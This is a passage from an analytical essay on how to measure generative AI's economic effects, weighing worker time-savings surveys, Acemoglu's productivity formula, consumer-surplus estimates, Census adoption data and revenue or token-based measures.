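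None of these task shares comes from records of what people do with AI. The worker survey allows a rough estimate that does. In August 2026 American workers spent 5.3% of their hours using generative AI and saved another 2.1%, so the same tasks would have taken 7.4% of hours without it. The saving on those tasks is 2.1/7.4, or 28%, almost the same as Acemoglu's 27%. The task share is higher than Acemoglu's, and the formula gives

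7.4% × 28% × 53.5% = 1.1%.

By this estimate, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, the gain already exceeds the one Acemoglu forecast for a decade. Other survey data suggest savings at least as large. A third of the workers surveyed by Lazer and colleagues said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9% said it saved them eight hours or more. Even if everyone saved only the minimum for their group, the average would be nearly an hour a week, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week.

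But the 1.1% assumes that workers judge their savings accurately and turn all of the saved time into output. They might finish early or spend longer checking their work. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no impact on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. A saving of 2.1% is about 50 minutes a week per worker, which an executive might not notice. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains at US firms lag behind the gains executives perceive.

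According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, had arrived faster than expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt AI in production.

A forecaster who used the wrong uptake figure could get almost any answer in this range. The 1.1% forecast is based on 40.5% of workers using AI. With everything else unchanged, substituting the executives' 78% would raise the forecast to 2.2%, and substituting the Census Bureau's 24.6% would lower it to 0.7%. Neither substitute is a count of workers, so neither belongs in the calculation, but headlines report all three figures as the rate of "AI adoption".

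### Replaced searches and new tasks

Time savings depend on what people would have done without AI. Suppose two employees each use a chatbot for two hours a week. One used to spend three hours a week finding the same information on Google and company websites, so the chatbot saves an hour a week. The other uses it to draft bids for contracts that the firm never had time to pursue. This saves no time but could bring in new business.

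Acemoglu's formula counts the hour that the first employee saves but not the second employee's bids, because a task that nobody did before has no earlier cost to reduce. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms' gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If so, a forecast based on time saved would miss much of the benefit.

A survey could also exaggerate the savings on new tasks. If it asks the second employee how long the bids would have taken without AI, the employee might honestly answer ten hours, and the survey would record eight hours saved. The firm has not saved eight hours, because nobody would have spent that time on the bids without AI. This may explain some of the very large savings that a few workers report.

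Most of the benefit of using chatbots at home is not counted in GDP, which measures goods and services that people and firms pay for. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to unblock a sink and gets the answer in one minute instead of five gains four minutes, but GDP is unchanged. If the answer means they don't call a plumber, GDP falls by the plumber's fee, though they are better off.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, tried to put a value on what GDP misses. They asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, and they estimated that 82 million people used it regularly:

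$98 × 12 months × 82 million = about $97 billion a year.

That is about a third of 1% of US GDP in 2024, and about 14 times the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States that year.

Unlike user counts, this method accounts for substitution. People who give up a chatbot can still use Google, so the sum they ask for should reflect only how much better the chatbot is for them than the next best option. Someone who used to ask Google all their questions might accept a few dollars, while someone who uses a chatbot as a tutor and has no affordable alternative would want much more.

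The estimate depends on people knowing what they would miss. The South Korean workers who gave up chatbots for four days found how laborious searching can be, and a user who has forgotten this might ask for too little money to give them up. People may also include the value of using a chatbot at work, part of which already shows up in GDP. A forecaster cannot simply multiply $98 by the number of users in 2026, because early users probably valued the tools more than later ones. Early users also differed in how much they searched, with those who took up chatbots in 2023 searching about four times as much as the average panel member.

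### What forecasters can take from the search case

Measures of intensity are more useful than measures of reach because a small group accounts for much of the effect. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9% of workers who saved eight hours or more a week contributed over half of all hours saved. The number of users can also change with little effect on hours saved. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers used generative AI in May 2026. By August, the share in Harvard's tracker had fallen by a tenth, to 40.5%, but the share of hours saved had fallen only from 2.2% to 2.1%. Perhaps the people who stopped, or who were on holiday in August, had never saved much time.

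Intensity also needs careful measurement. Chat records show what people ask, but Bick and colleagues warn that indexes built from them tend to assign too many chats to generic activities shared by many occupations. A nurse and a lawyer who both ask for help with an email look the same in the records, although the emails serve different kinds of work.

Forecasters should also measure the activity that AI displaces. Comscore could show a fall in searches among chatbot users only because it had recorded those people's searches before they started using a chatbot. Workplace surveys seldom have an equivalent record. An employer could create one by measuring how long staff spend using search engines, consulting reference works and asking colleagues, both before and after it introduces a chatbot. The record has to cover many activities, because the engineering students said that chatbots replaced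 textbooks and office hours as well as search engines.

Effects can take months to appear and can change direction. New chatbot users, for example, searched more at first and less only after about 20 weeks. Workplace effects may be slower still, because firms have to reorganise work as well as buy a tool. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, though most had seen no effect so far.

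Executives' expectations about AI's effects remain untested, but firms seem to know their own adoption plans. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by early October 24.6% were. Surveys of plans can therefore help forecast uptake six months ahead, but the effects may not arrive when expected. When the bureau asked firms in the winter of 2023–24 whether AI had changed their total employment, 5.4% said it had, according to Tabarrok. Two years later, when far more firms said they used AI, the figure was 4.3%, split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

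Published definitions let readers tell whether a figure changed because behaviour changed or because the question did. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes another change to the Census question, in October 2026. After a presidential executive order, the bureau began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. In Kent Applied's table, the share of all firms using AI was 24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys.

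Among health care businesses the share dropped from 27.6% to 24.6%. That isn't clear evidence that the new name had an effect, because the share fell by the same amount in February, from 21.6% to 18.6%, when the question stayed the same. Anyone can make this comparison because the bureau published both wordings and the dates of the change. OpenAI has published nothing similar for its claim to a fifth of Google's volume, so if that ratio rises next year, outsiders won't know whether people asked more questions or OpenAI changed how it counts them.

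Short runs of data can mislead even when the question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data where AI use among the largest firms appeared to be falling. Willison's updated version shows about 40% of those firms using AI a year later. The survey question's broader wording accounts for part of the rise, but the share also grew under that same wording, from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

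### Revenue and computing power as measures of impact

Some analysts would track spending and computing power instead of user counts. Businesses rarely keep paying for something that doesn't help them, and the people who save the most time are also likely to spend the most. Allen suggests that the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and providers charge for, could reveal more about how intensively people use AI than surveys do. Heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI, no matter how many other workers ignore it.

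Ramp's data support this view. ChatGPT has by far the most users of any chatbot, but FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share of businesses paying OpenAI has levelled off since late 2025, and that more businesses in the index now pay Anthropic than any other provider. A forecast of effects on business based on the number of people using each chatbot would therefore give Anthropic far too little weight.

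FRED Blog notes that Ramp's payment-based index misses free tools, AI features built into other software, and how intensively firms use what they buy. Benaich adds that a firm can pay for subscriptions its staff seldom open. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, while 37% credited AI with any positive effect on operating profit. The profit question measures economic impact more directly than payment data do, but the answers depend on managers' opinions of what profits would have been without AI.

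Computing power is harder to interpret because models change so quickly. An agent that succeeds on the fifth try uses about five times as many tokens as one that succeeds on the first, for the same result. Revenue is also hard to interpret because prices change. If a provider halves its price and customers use twice as much, revenue stays the same while the work done may have doubled.

Revenue can also stay the same when behaviour changes, since chatbots could replace many of the searches that advertisers don't pay for without reducing Google's income. Spending is probably the better guide to AI's effect on paid work, particularly in software, where customers pay for what they use. For consumers, spending reflects little of the benefit, since most people use chatbots for free.
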